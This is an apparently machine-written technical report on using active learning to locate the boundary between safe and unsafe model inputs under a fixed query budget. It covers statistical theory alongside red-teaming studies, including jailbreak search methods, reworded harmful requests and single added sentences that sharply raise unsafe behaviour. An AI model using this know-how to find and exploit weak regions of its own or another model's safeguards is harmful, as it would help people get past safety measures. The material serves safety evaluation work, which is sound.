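# Active learning for locating the boundary between safe and unsafe model inputs under a fixed query budget

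## The task: locating a boundary with a fixed number of queries

Active learning is a branch of statistics and machine learning in which the learner chooses its own data points one at a time, using the answers it already has. In safety testing, each data point is an input to an AI model, such as a prompt to a language model, and the answer is a verdict on whether the model's response is safe or unsafe. A boundary separates the inputs that draw safe responses from those that draw unsafe ones. An evaluator who can send only a limited number of inputs wants to locate that boundary as precisely as possible. Statisticians have worked out the best achievable precision for idealised versions of this problem.

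Evaluators' working conditions limit how many inputs they can test. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that AI companies often restrict outside evaluators to black-box access. This lets them query the model and read its outputs, sometimes along with its written reasoning, but not inspect its weights or internal activations. Evaluators also have little time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, which test models before release, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), several testers often share a single access point with a cap on its traffic, and they reach the cap quickly. The theory represents all these limits as a budget of n queries, where a query is one input to the model plus a judgement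 of the answer as safe or unsafe.

### Finding a failure, estimating a rate, locating a boundary

How an evaluator should use n queries depends on what they want to know. For software-controlled machines, *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes three aims: finding a failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, where it uses simulated conversations both to discover new kinds of misbehaviour and to predict how common misbehaviour will be after release. Locating a boundary is a separate aim that requires different queries.

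An evaluator who wants to find one failure should look where failure seems most likely and can stop after finding one. A failure that others can reproduce proves that the model can fail that way. A search that finds no failure is much harder to interpret. Kaur (2026) shows in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the value of such a search depends on how often it would find failures in dangerous models and in acceptable ones. If it would find one 90% of the time in either kind, finding none gives no information about which kind was tested.

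To estimate how often failures occur, the evaluator has to sample inputs roughly as users would send them and count the failures. This requires many samples when failures are rare. Kaur calculates that a model with a 1% harm rate has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 prompts without a harmful answer. By the same formula, a harm rate of 0.01% requires about 30,000 prompts. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes this problem in a small language model, Qwen3-8B, tested before and after it was trained to write a more secure piece of code. Two thousand answers from each version typically contained no failures, which was too few answers to estimate either rate. Measuring the two rates directly took a few hundred thousand answers in total.

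An accurate failure rate does not show which inputs fail. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, put 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark to the model Qwen 2.5 7B. The share of unsafe answers was 7.50% with five answers per prompt and 7.54% with 150, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer rose from 771 to 1,554. Five answers per prompt were therefore enough to estimate the rate but exposed only about half of the failing prompts. The missed failures were partly predictable from the text of the prompts. Broadwater and Broadwater used that text to rank the prompts that had produced no unsafe answers in the five-answer round, and 40.8% of the riskiest tenth later failed, compared with 16.0% of all the prompts ranked. Mapping where a model fails with a limited number of queries requires some regularity of this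 kind.

Queries deep inside the safe or unsafe region give an evaluator little information about the boundary, because their results are predictable. The informative queries lie in between. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) builds a search on this idea. The search rewards a prompt for having a pass probability p close to one half, using the formula 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, whereas red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) looks for failures. The paper uses the resulting prompts to place models on a scale of difficulty more than to map the boundary, but the same reasoning about where to place queries applies to both. One set of queries cannot easily serve every aim, however. Queries close to the boundary come back unsafe about half the time regardless of the unsafe region's size, so their raw count cannot be used as a failure rate.

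### The unsafe probability, and an example

Suppose that a rule maps every input to a point x with d coordinates, each between 0 and 1. The unsafe probability η(x) is the chance that the judge labels the answer to a query at x unsafe. Labels can vary at the same x because many prompts can share a point and because language models choose their words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a model with safety training. When the model gave one answer per request, always choosing the most likely next word, 1.6% of the requests drew a harmful answer. When it sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74.0% drew at least one harmful answer. So η is small but not zero for many requests, and a single safe answer is weak evidence of safety.

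Dividing inputs into safe and unsafe requires a threshold τ. A point counts as unsafe when η, its probability of an unsafe answer, is above τ, and the boundary is the set of points where η crosses τ. Most of the theory takes τ = 1/2, so a point is unsafe when an unsafe answer is more likely than a safe one. By that standard, a request that produces one harmful answer in a thousand is well inside the safe region, so an evaluator will want a lower threshold for grave harms.

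In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should map whole regions of unsafe behaviour instead of collecting single failures. They place prompts on a square. The horizontal coordinate, called u here, is how indirectly a prompt makes its request, from 0 for a plain request to 1 for a highly metaphorical or hypothetical one. The vertical coordinate, v, is how much authority the prompt claims, from 0 for none to 1 for a strong administrator or expert persona. With 15,000 queries per model, their method looks for the worst-scoring prompt in each of 625 cells, and that score is not a probability. This report uses their coordinates and budget for an example in which the task is to find where the probability η(u, v) crosses 1/2. All arithmetic on the example, here and later, is illustrative and does not come from their paper.

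### Active, passive and adaptive

A passive evaluator chooses all n points before seeing any answers, either on a grid or at random, while an active evaluator chooses each point after seeing the answers so far. In their 2007 manuscript *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, Castro and Nowak define the active rule as a function of all earlier points, all earlier answers and, optionally, a random number. For both kinds of evaluator, a query at x returns "unsafe" with probability η(x), regardless of earlier answers. Castro and Nowak also assume that the evaluator can query any point, which for prompts means that somebody can write a prompt with coordinates close to any given u and v.

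Many authors call this style of querying "adaptive". Castro and Nowak avoid the word because statisticians also use it for methods that work well without advance knowledge of how regular the problem is. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) uses the first sense when it contrasts "adaptive querying" with "passive testing". Locatelli, Carpentier and Kpotufe (2017) use the second in *An Adaptive Strategy for Active Learning with Smooth Decision Boundary*. Their method chooses its queries actively, and they call it adaptive because it does not require advance knowledge of how smooth the boundary is or how noisy the answers are. From here on, "active" refers to the choice of queries, and "adaptive" only to methods that reach the best rate without being given the smoothness or the noise level.

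### What the theory assumes about the boundary

If the boundary could be any shape whatever, no finite number of queries would pin it down, since it might do anything between two neighbouring points. Castro and Nowak therefore start with a simple family, the boundary fragments. A boundary fragment is the graph of one function g, with everything above the graph unsafe and everything below it safe. In the example, each level of indirection u has a single level of authority g(u) at which the model turns:

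(u, v) is unsafe exactly when v ≥ g(u).

With more than two coordinates, g is a function of the first d − 1 and gives a height in the last. The definition of a boundary fragment excludes a region of unsafe prompts surrounded by safe ones. It also excludes a model that complies with a moderately authoritative request but refuses both less and more authoritative ones. Castro and Nowak grant that the family may look artificial, but defend it as a way to find out what is possible in principle.

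The next assumption limits how wildly g can wander. Mathematicians call g Hölder smooth with exponent α and constant λ when, for α up to 1,

|g(u) − g(u′)| ≤ λ·|u − u′|^α for every pair u, u′.

With α = 1 this is a limit on steepness. The boundary may have corners, like a mountain ridge, but no stretch of it can be steeper than λ. For α between 1 and 2 the comparison is with the tangent line at u′ instead of the height there, and the gap between boundary and tangent must stay below λ·|u − u′|^α. A boundary with α = 2 has no corners and bends only gradually, like the outline of a hill. (For still larger α, a polynomial of higher degree takes the tangent's place.)

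Smoothness lets the evaluator narrow down where the boundary lies at points it has not queried. Suppose λ = 1 and the evaluator knows exactly where the boundary crosses the line u = 0.5. At u = 0.6, a boundary with α = 1 can have moved by at most 0.1. With α = 2, it lies within 0.01 of the tangent line, which the evaluator can find from a few crossings close together. With α = 1/2, it may have moved by 0.32, so the known crossing is not much help.

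Spreading queries evenly can waste most of them when the boundary is smooth. If the square is divided into 25 by 25 cells, with 24 of the 15,000 queries in each, a boundary with α = 1 and λ = 1 touches at most two cells in each column, or 50 in all. It misses at least 575 cells, so at least 13,800 queries fall in cells that the boundary doesn't touch.

The last assumption concerns η itself. Close to the boundary the answers may be almost a coin toss, and how quickly they become clearer with distance decides how hard the boundary is to find. Locatelli and colleagues require, for some c > 0 and some κ ≥ 1,

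|η(x) − 1/2| ≥ c·|distance to the boundary|^(κ−1),

where the distance runs vertically, from v to g(u). Castro and Nowak use nearly the same condition, but demand it only where η is already close to 1/2, and they add a matching upper limit so that η cannot leave 1/2 too fast either.

With κ = 1, the distance is raised to the power 0 and drops out, so the unsafe probability jumps at the boundary. For c = 0.3, it is at most 0.2 just below the boundary and at least 0.8 just above it, and a few repeated queries will show which side a point is on, however close it is. With κ = 2, the unsafe probability crosses 1/2 at a constant slope. For c = 1, a point 0.1 above the boundary has an unsafe probability of at least 0.6, but a point 0.01 above it may have only 0.51, and telling 0.51 from 0.5 takes thousands of answers. A larger κ means a flatter crossing. With κ = 3 and the same c, the condition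 guarantees only 0.51 at a point 0.1 above the boundary. Castro and Nowak think κ = 2 is the most likely case in practice, because errors in measuring the coordinates blur a jump into a slope. That argument has some force for prompts, since the coordinates in Munshi and colleagues' experiment are themselves a language model's estimates.

### Two ways to be wrong

After spending the budget, the evaluator draws an estimated boundary ĝ and can measure its error in two ways. The first is the largest vertical distance between ĝ and the true boundary g, written ‖ĝ − g‖∞. The second is excess risk, which is how much more likely the estimated map is to predict a verdict wrongly than a perfect map. Even a perfect map makes some errors because answers are random. Where η = 0.8, predicting "unsafe" is wrong 20% of the time and predicting "safe" is wrong 80% of the time, so a map that predicts "safe"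 there adds 0.6 to the chance of error. In general, a point on the wrong side adds |2η(x) − 1|, and the excess risk is the average of this quantity over all inputs, counting zero wherever the estimated map agrees with the perfect one.

The largest vertical distance between the true and estimated boundaries can differ a lot from the excess risk. Suppose the true boundary dips in one place, in a V-shaped notch 0.1 wide and 0.05 deep, and the estimate runs straight across it. The largest vertical distance is 0.05, but the notch covers only 0.0025 of the square, so if inputs are spread evenly the excess risk is at most 0.0025. An evaluator who wants to promise that every prompt below a certain line is safe needs the vertical distance, because somebody may find the notch and use it. Excess risk suits an evaluator who wants to predict how the model will behave across many ordinary prompts, for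 instance to decide which ones a person should review.

Mistakes near the boundary also add little to the excess risk, because η is close to 1/2 there and even the perfect map does little better than chance. On a single line with κ = 2, Castro and Nowak's calculation shows that the excess risk grows at most with the square of the distance between the estimated and true boundaries, so an error ten times smaller can reduce the excess risk by a factor of a hundred.

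Safety evaluators should be careful with excess risk for two reasons. It gives the same weight to calling a dangerous prompt safe as to calling a safe prompt dangerous, and it depends on how inputs are distributed. Castro and Nowak assume that inputs are spread evenly over the square, but real users' inputs will not be.

### What a minimax rate is

The theory's main results are minimax rates, which describe how fast the smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve falls as n grows. A method's worst-case error is its largest error over all combinations of boundary and unsafe probability that satisfy a fixed set of assumptions, such as boundary fragments with a given α, λ, κ and c. Establishing a minimax rate requires proving that no method can do better and giving a method that does as well, or nearly.

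For a single crossing with κ = 2, Castro and Nowak find that excess risk after n queries falls as 1/n for the best active method, up to a logarithmic factor, and as n^(−2/3) for the best passive one. Doubling the budget therefore cuts excess risk by roughly half for the active method and by about 37% for the passive one.

A rate leaves out constant factors. Castro and Nowak write "const" for the factor in front, and their lower bounds hold for n "large enough". At realistic budgets, the constant can easily matter more than the exponent. For example, if the active error were 100/n (the 100 is invented) and the passive error 1/n^(2/3), then at 15,000 queries the active error would be 0.0067 and the passive error 0.0016. The active method would become more accurate only after a million queries. An evaluator can therefore learn from a rate how error falls with more queries and which features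 make a problem hard, but not how accurate a map from 15,000 queries will be.

### Why choosing queries can pay

The advantage of active querying is easiest to see when answers contain no noise, so that η is 0 on the safe side and 1 on the unsafe side. Suppose the indirection u is fixed and the model becomes unsafe at an authority level of 0.37. The evaluator queries the midpoint, 0.5, and the answer is unsafe, so the crossing lies between 0 and 0.5. The next midpoint, 0.25, is safe. Then 0.375 is unsafe and 0.3125 is safe, so after four queries the crossing lies in an interval of length 1/16. This method, called bisection, halves the interval with every query, so after n queries the midpoint of the remaining interval is within 2^−(n+1) of the crossing. Ten queries leave an interval of length 1/1024. A passive evaluator needs 1,023 evenly spaced points to get intervals that short, and nearly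 all of those points will be far from the crossing.

Over the whole map, active querying reduces the largest error by about a factor of ten compared with an even grid. With 15,000 noiseless queries, an active evaluator can bisect along 1,500 evenly spaced vertical lines, using ten queries on each. If α = 1 and λ = 1, the boundary's height changes very little between neighboring lines, and the largest vertical error is less than 0.001. An even grid of 122 by 122 points uses about as many queries and has an error of up to 0.008.

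Castro and Nowak call the noiseless setting very restrictive and seldom relevant in practice, but plain bisection depends on it completely. If the first answer in the search above had wrongly been "safe", the evaluator would have permanently discarded the lower half of the line, which contains the boundary. Correct answers after that would have moved the estimate down towards 0.5, leaving it at least 0.13 from the true boundary however many queries followed. When each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are right is only 35%.

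## Coordinates for prompts, and the measured shape of the boundary

The theory applies to points in a cube, but prompts are strings of text, and two strings have no natural midpoint for an evaluator to query next. A descriptor is the rule that assigns coordinates to each prompt. The same model can have a smooth boundary under one descriptor and a ragged one under another. When Munshi and colleagues call a model's behaviour continuous, they mean continuous in the coordinates they assign, not in the number of words changed.

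### Scored qualities and embeddings

A descriptor can be a short list of qualities that a language model scores. In Munshi and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5-Mini scored the indirection u and the authority v of each prompt. A map with two such coordinates is easy to read, and a developer would know what to work on after a finding like "the model becomes unsafe once the authority claimed in a prompt scores above 0.6". However, the two scores leave out everything else about a prompt, including its subject, language and length, so a request for medical advice and a request for malware can have the same coordinates.

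Equal differences in score may also not be equal changes in the prompt, so going from 0.2 to 0.3 on the authority scale may not be as large a change as going from 0.7 to 0.8. If the scorer gives many different levels of authority a 0.5 and the next level up a 0.7, a gradual change in the tested model's behaviour will look like a jump. Some descriptors have no distances at all. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) sorts prompts by the kind of approach they take, the way they encode their text, and their length. The kinds of approach have no order, so it makes no sense to ask whether the boundary is smooth across them.

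An embedding keeps much more of the prompt. It is a list of numbers that a neural network, called the encoder, computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The encoder in Munshi and colleagues' experiment, all-mpnet-base-v2, produces 768 numbers, which is far too many for a map. An even grid of 15,000 queries has 122 points along each axis in two dimensions, 24 in three, 11 in four and only two in ten.

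Evaluators can use principal component analysis to reduce an embedding to the few directions along which prompts vary most. Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this with the tested models' own internal activations in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*. In two dimensions, harmless and harmful prompts formed separate clusters, and harmless prompts that models tend to refuse often lay near the border between them. Evaluators with black-box access cannot see those activations. They can run a separate encoder on the text, but its main directions reflect how prompts differ in general, which may have little to do with what makes the tested model unsafe.

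Distance in an embedding measures how similar two texts are, but gives little indication of which is more dangerous. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (2026) tested this on models' answers with four encoders. An answer's closeness to the average safe answer predicted its safety only weakly, and sometimes in the wrong direction. Simple features of style predicted it better. The ranking of answers by safety improved when the method also had explicit examples to contrast with the safe ones. Prompts probably present the same problem, because a harmful request and a harmless one can share nearly all their words. The boundary may then have to pass between points that are close together in the embedding.

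### Reaching a chosen point

Castro and Nowak let the evaluator query any point in the cube. With prompts, the evaluator can either write one for the chosen point (membership query synthesis) or pick the nearest one from an existing pool (pool-based sampling).

Writing a prompt with chosen coordinates takes some trial and error. In half of their steps, Munshi and colleagues asked a language model to shift an existing prompt along one of the two axes, then scored the new prompt and filed it by its measured position. An evaluator who wants a prompt at u = 0.5 and v = 0.25 could write several drafts, score them all, and send the tested model only the draft closest to that point. Scoring costs money but doesn't use up the budget of n queries, because a different model does it. Embeddings can be used in a similar way. In a tenth of their steps, Munshi and colleagues took a point between the embeddings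 of two prompts and turned it back into text.

Wang and colleagues generated prompts to reach a target pass probability of one half, instead of a pair of coordinates. Their method combines a plain request with modifiers that make the test harder to pass. It tends to add modifiers when the model passes too easily and remove them when it fails too often. On harmful requests, the average predicted pass rate was between 0.47 and 0.63 for seven of nine models, and 0.71 and 0.83 for the other two. This kind of steering usually works, but evaluators still need to check the pass rates of the resulting prompts.

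A pool of existing prompts can come from real users and avoids the artificial style of prompts written by a model, but it has gaps. If 10,000 prompts were spread evenly over the square, neighbours would be about 0.01 apart, and a bisection along one vertical line would run out of prompts after six or seven steps. In ten dimensions the gaps would be about 0.4. Real pools are also uneven and may have almost no prompts near the boundary. No number of queries can locate the boundary more finely than the gaps around it, unless the evaluator relies on smoothness to fill them.

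### Different prompts at the same point

Two prompts with the same coordinates can behave quite differently, because the coordinates leave so much out. Write p(s) for the chance that prompt s draws an unsafe answer. The unsafe probability at a point is then an average:

η(x) = the mean of p(s) over the prompts s that the evaluator's source produces at x.

If the evaluator sends a new prompt from point x for every query, each answer is unsafe with probability η(x), as the theory assumes, and the differences between prompts become part of the noise. Repeating one prompt s measures only p(s). Suppose half the prompts at x always get unsafe answers and the other half never do. Then η(x) is 0.5, but a hundred repeats of one prompt will give either all unsafe or all safe answers.

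Averaging over prompts can also turn a sharp boundary into a gradual one. Suppose that each request on the line u = 0.5 has its own exact level of authority, below which the model refuses and above which it complies, and that these levels are spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.8. Each request then has a jump (κ = 1), but η, averaged over requests, rises linearly from 0 at v = 0.4 to 1 at v = 0.8. It crosses 1/2 at v = 0.6 with a slope of 2.5, so the map as a whole has κ = 2. Evaluators therefore have a second reason, besides errors in the coordinates, to expect κ = 2.

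The average also depends on where the prompts come from. An evaluator whose prompts are blunter, or cover more dangerous subjects, will find a different boundary for the same model with the same coordinates.

Wang and colleagues give each prompt a single coordinate, its difficulty, and each model a matching ability. The predicted chance of passing is 1/(1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)). On the harmful requests they wrote near each model's boundary, actual pass rates typically differed from the prediction by 0.16 to 0.34, depending on the model. With 40 trials per request, chance alone would account for about 0.08. Some of the remainder comes from the formula's poor fit, but either way, an evaluator may well find that a prompt predicted to pass half the time passes 30% or 70% of the time.

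### A map of three models

Munshi and colleagues made maps with the running example's coordinates. Their search method, MAP-Elites, stores the highest-scoring prompt found so far in each of the 25 × 25 cells and alters stored prompts to make new ones. It began with 100 prompts on varied harms and used the full 15,000 queries on each model. Two judges, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored every answer from 0 to 1 in ten categories of harm, and the highest of the ten became the prompt's score.

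For Llama-3-8B, the search filled 394 of the 625 cells, and 370 of those (93.9%) scored above 0.5. For GPT-OSS-20B, it filled 227 cells, and 146 of those (64.3%) scored above 0.5. For GPT-5-Mini, it filled 452 cells, and none scored above 0.5. Munshi and colleagues gave the same budget to four other methods: random prompts; PAIR and TAP, which use a language model to rewrite prompts based on earlier answers; and GCG, which normally needs access to a model's internals. The table gives the share of cells each method filled, then the number of cells that scored above 0.5.

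| Method | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 63.0%; 370 | 36.3%; 146 | 72.3%; 0 |
| PAIR | 61.4%; 291 | 63.2%; 73 | 58.6%; 0 |
| TAP | 41.8%; 255 | 25.6%; 68 | 30.1%; 0 |
| GCG | 7.2%; 173 | 34.7%; 0 | not run |
| Random prompts | 5.3%; 30 | 0.8%; 3 | 9.0%; 0 |

(One entry must be wrong. GCG filled 7.2% of the cells for Llama-3-8B, which is 45 cells, so it cannot have found 173 cells above 0.5.)

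The worst score in a cell tends to rise with the number of queries. Suppose a cell gets 24 queries, an even share of the budget, and each prompt in it has a 10% chance of scoring above 0.5. With τ = 1/2, the cell is well inside the safe region, but there is a 92% chance that at least one of the 24 queries scores above 0.5. A chance of just under 3% per prompt is enough to make that probability 50%. In effect, the map uses a threshold of about 3% instead of 50%, and an even lower one in cells that got more queries. An evaluator worried about rare but serious failures might prefer a low threshold, but would want to choose it and keep it the same across the map.

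The result also depends heavily on the search method. On GPT-OSS-20B, with the same coordinates and budget, 64.3% of the cells MAP-Elites filled were above 0.5, compared with 18.5% of those PAIR filled.

The blank cells are also hard to interpret. A prompt's coordinates don't depend on the model that answers it, so random prompts should fill about the same number of cells for every model. They filled 9.0% for GPT-5-Mini but only 0.8% for GPT-OSS-20B, or five of the 625 cells. The 100 varied starting prompts alone should occupy more than that. Munshi and colleagues' settings include a "quality threshold" of 0.05 for empty cells, and the most likely explanation is that a cell counts as empty when its worst answer scored close to zero. If so, much of the blank area on GPT-OSS-20B's map was visited and found safe, and the 146 unsafe cells are better reported as a share of all 625, which is 23%.

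GPT-5-Mini's highest score was exactly 0.50, and its average was 0.47. This may also be due to the scoring. The settings give the judges' votes and their stated confidence equal weight, so an answer that both judges vote safe may not be able to score above 0.5. If so, the 0.47 average doesn't mean that the model was halfway to causing harm.

Llama-3-8B was unsafe almost everywhere and GPT-5-Mini nowhere, so of the three maps, only GPT-OSS-20B's shows much of a boundary. Its high scores cluster where indirection is low and authority is low to moderate, and again along the top edge, where authority is highest. Horizontal bands of high scores also run across the map at authority levels of about 0.25 to 0.35 and 0.65 to 0.85, with patches of low scores between them. Raising authority while holding indirection fixed therefore crosses the boundary several times. Munshi and colleagues call the pattern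 rough and fragmented, and note that small changes in a prompt's coordinates can flip the result.

Part of this raggedness may come from the method. A cell that got many prompts can look unsafe next to a similar cell that got few. The scorer may also give certain numbers more often than others, which would put more prompts in the cells at those numbers. In Munshi and colleagues' smaller tests on five other models, the twelve worst cells listed as failures for all five models lie in just five rows and five columns of the grid, most of them not adjacent. This pattern seems more likely to come from the scorer than from a property shared by five models from three companies.

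The smaller tests used 3,000 queries each and included newer models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, three runs filled an average of 23% of the cells and found an average of 85 cells above 0.5, with very little difference between runs. For Mistral Large 3, the average number of cells above 0.5 was 146, with a standard deviation of 77, so two runs on the same model could produce quite different maps at that budget.

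Mitra's study is a smaller version of the same idea. It sorts prompts by six kinds of approach, six encodings and six bands of length, which gives 216 cells, and the search filled 36 of them. On most of the four models, the search ran for 30 rounds of 30 prompts. The judge looked for refusal phrases and scored ambiguous answers 0.4. It misjudged about 12% of the 50 answers that Mitra checked by hand. Devstral-small-2, which had no dedicated safety training, reached the top score of 1.0 with every kind of approach. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 0.8 with some kinds but not others, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above 0.4. As in Munshi and colleagues' maps, the models at the two extremes, here Devstral-small-2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, show no boundary in the chosen coordinates.

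### How alike are paraphrases?

A more direct test of smoothness is to reword a prompt slightly and see whether the result changes. Most studies that do this record whether the model refuses, but the refusal boundary differs from the boundary of unsafe output. A model can refuse a harmless question, or respond to a risky request without refusing or causing harm.

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much safety can vary among answers that aren't refusals. The study tested 20 models on 115 requests that have both legitimate and harmful uses, and the models almost never refused outright. When a model steered the request towards a safer task, the judge found 18.7% of the answers unsafe. When it stayed on the topic but kept to generalities, 58.1% were unsafe. A map of refusals would put both kinds of answer on the same side of the boundary.

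Uppaal and colleagues also measured unsafe output across five wordings of each request. Averaged over the models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all five wordings drew safe answers for 53.2% of requests and unsafe answers for 21.4%, and the remaining 25.4% were mixed. Some of the mixed results are probably due to chance, because most of the models' output was sampled partly at random. If all five wordings of a request had the same 5% chance of an unsafe answer, 23% of such requests would still give mixed results.

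Different wordings of the same request tended to get similar answers. Between 26% and 42% of all answers were unsafe, depending on how the mixed sets divide. If answers to wordings of one request were no more alike than answers to wordings of different requests, at most 22% of the sets would be entirely safe and at most 1.3% entirely unsafe. The real figures are far higher, although this calculation treats the 20 models as one, which exaggerates the contrast somewhat. From a model's answer to one wording, we can therefore predict much about its answer to another, and mapping the boundary with few queries depends on this.

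Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, took about 65 harmful requests that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had refused, reworded each one 25 times, and classified the answers by hand. GPT-4o refused 95.6% of the rewordings and GPT-4.1 refused 94.7%. But for 27.7% of the original requests with GPT-4o and 31.8% with GPT-4.1, at least one rewording got an answer that was not a full refusal. Heverin interprets this as a sign that the boundary is unstable.

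The same numbers can support the opposite reading, that behaviour was fairly steady around most requests. If GPT-4o's lapses had been spread evenly over all its requests, 67% of the requests would have had at least one, but most had none. The subject of a request mattered much more than its wording. Neither model complied with any reworded request for malware code, whereas GPT-4.1 complied at least partly with 24% of the reworded requests for one kind of harmful text. Two coordinates that ignore the subject would mix these kinds of request together.

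In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) studied harmless prompts that sound risky. They generated five paraphrases for each of 2,000 starting prompts and kept those that passed checks on meaning, wording and harmlessness, which left 10,724 prompts. Nine models responded to each prompt with randomness switched off, so any difference in how a model treated two paraphrases came from their wording. Refusal rates ranged from 1.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 62.2% for Llama 2 13B.

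For each refused prompt, Anonto and colleagues then found the five most similar prompts that the same model had accepted. They computed a "confusion" score from the differences in word embeddings, in the model's word-by-word probabilities and in how improbable the whole text was under the model. Mistral 7B refused 499 prompts and Qwen 3 8B refused 500, but 40.9% of Mistral's refusals scored at least 0.75, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. Anonto and colleagues conclude that two models with the same refusal rate can have very different boundaries.

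That may be true, but the score is an awkward measure of how ragged a boundary is. It goes up when a refused prompt differs more from its accepted neighbours, while a ragged boundary would separate prompts that hardly differ. A count of paraphrase sets that contain both refusals and answers would be easier to interpret. The study's more useful finding here is that confusion scores varied widely even among prompts with an embedding similarity between 0.9 and 1.0. Nearly identical embeddings therefore do not guarantee that the tested model processes two prompts alike.

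### Smooth, single-valued and low-dimensional?

The theory's simplest case assumes that the boundary is smooth, that each vertical line crosses it once, and that a few coordinates are enough to describe an input. Smoothness has the most support, both from the agreement between paraphrases and from studies that change prompts in graded steps. *RefusalBench* (2025) gave models questions with increasingly flawed background material, and every model refused more often as the flaws grew. The largest rise, 47 percentage points on average, came between the low and medium levels. These were refusals to answer from bad information rather than safety refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), which is closer to safety, found that models refuse harmless prompts less often as rewording takes them further from the harmful requests used in safety training. Both studies report averages over many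 prompts, which can change gradually even when each prompt flips suddenly. They also use about three steps each, too few to estimate the smoothness α or the noise exponent κ.

Munshi and colleagues estimate that Llama-3-8B's score changes by at most 6.75 per unit of distance. If the unit is the side of the map, the score can go from 0 to 1 within 0.15 of that side, or less than four cells. But limiting how fast the score changes doesn't limit how jagged the boundary can be. For any boundary, we can define η as 1/2 plus a tenth of the distance to the boundary on the unsafe side, and 1/2 minus a tenth of that distance on the safe side. This η changes by at most 0.1 per unit of distance, however jagged the boundary is.

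A small change in the text can produce a large change in behaviour. In *History Anchors* (2026), four leading models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4) chose an unsafe action in none of 100 scenarios. Adding one sentence to their instructions raised the rate to between 91% and 98%. Whether this counts as a jump depends on the descriptor. A coordinate that measured the content of the added instruction would place the two versions of the prompt far apart, and the boundary between them could be smooth. The two coordinates of the running example, however, might place both versions at the same point.

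The assumption of a single crossing looks weaker. GPT-OSS-20B's map contradicts it, and so does Llama-3-8B's, where narrow bands of lower scores interrupt the unsafe region at authority levels near 0.35, 0.55 and 0.80. This evidence is not conclusive, because maps of worst scores can create false islands. But the only support for a single crossing is the steady rises and falls in the graded studies, which is limited evidence. Evaluators would be safer checking a few vertical lines for extra crossings before trusting a method that assumes there are none, or using methods built for fragmented regions.

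Two coordinates are almost certainly too few. Heverin's results show that the subject of a request matters, and Pan and colleagues' results show that its language does too. Pan and colleagues collected harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. They then selected the prompts whose activations in the tested models lay furthest along a single direction, which runs from harmful prompts towards harmless ones that models commonly refuse. LLaMA2-7B refused 6.0% of the whole English collection and 61.3% of the selected English prompts, but only about 1% of the selected Italian prompts. The direction was therefore very informative for this model in English. It was much less informative for the 8B version of DeepSeek-R1, whose refusal rate rose only from 1.6% to 2.1%.

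*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that eleven kinds of refusal correspond to different directions in a model's activations. But pushing the model along any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much, so the directions have something in common. A moderate number of coordinates might be enough, though none of these studies shows which ones or how many. An evaluator can also keep the map two-dimensional by fixing the subject and the language. Dividing the budget among ten subjects would leave 1,500 queries for each map.

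All the models in these studies are older than the leading models in use in December 2026, and those with a full map of 15,000 queries are also small or inexpensive. Retraining can move a boundary a long way. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering ordinary political questions, then tested it on 1,539 pairs of prompts that shared a topic but differed in intent. One version refused 91.9% of the harmful prompts and 32.9% of the harmless ones. After training on similar pairs, the figures were 87.7% and 4.2%. The boundary became much sharper without a change in architecture, so the shape measured on one model is weak evidence about its successor.

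## Labels: repeated sampling, judge errors and the choice of threshold

The labels are noisy because the model samples its words at random, prompts with the same coordinates differ, and the judge, usually another language model, makes mistakes. Extra queries average out only some of this noise.

### Which noise averages out

The benefit of a repeat depends on what the evaluator repeats.

| What the evaluator repeats | Random choice of words | Differences between prompts | Judge's random slips | Judge's consistent errors |
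|---|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict on one answer | remains | remains | averages out | remains |
| The same prompt, with a new answer | averages out | remains | averages out | remains |
| The query, with a new prompt from the same point | averages out | averages out | averages out | remains |

The chance of a harmful answer can vary greatly between prompts, even when they make the same request. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each and estimated the chance of a harmful answer to every version. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's chance was about one in ten million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. An evaluator who sent the original 10,000 times would almost certainly see no harmful answers.

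New prompts are therefore a better use of the budget than repeats, unless the evaluator cares about one prompt in particular. If N queries at a point cover k different prompts equally, the variance of the measured rate is

B/k + W/N,

where B is the variance between prompts in their chance of an unsafe answer, and W is the average variance between answers to a single prompt. Only the first term depends on k, and it is smallest when every query uses a new prompt.

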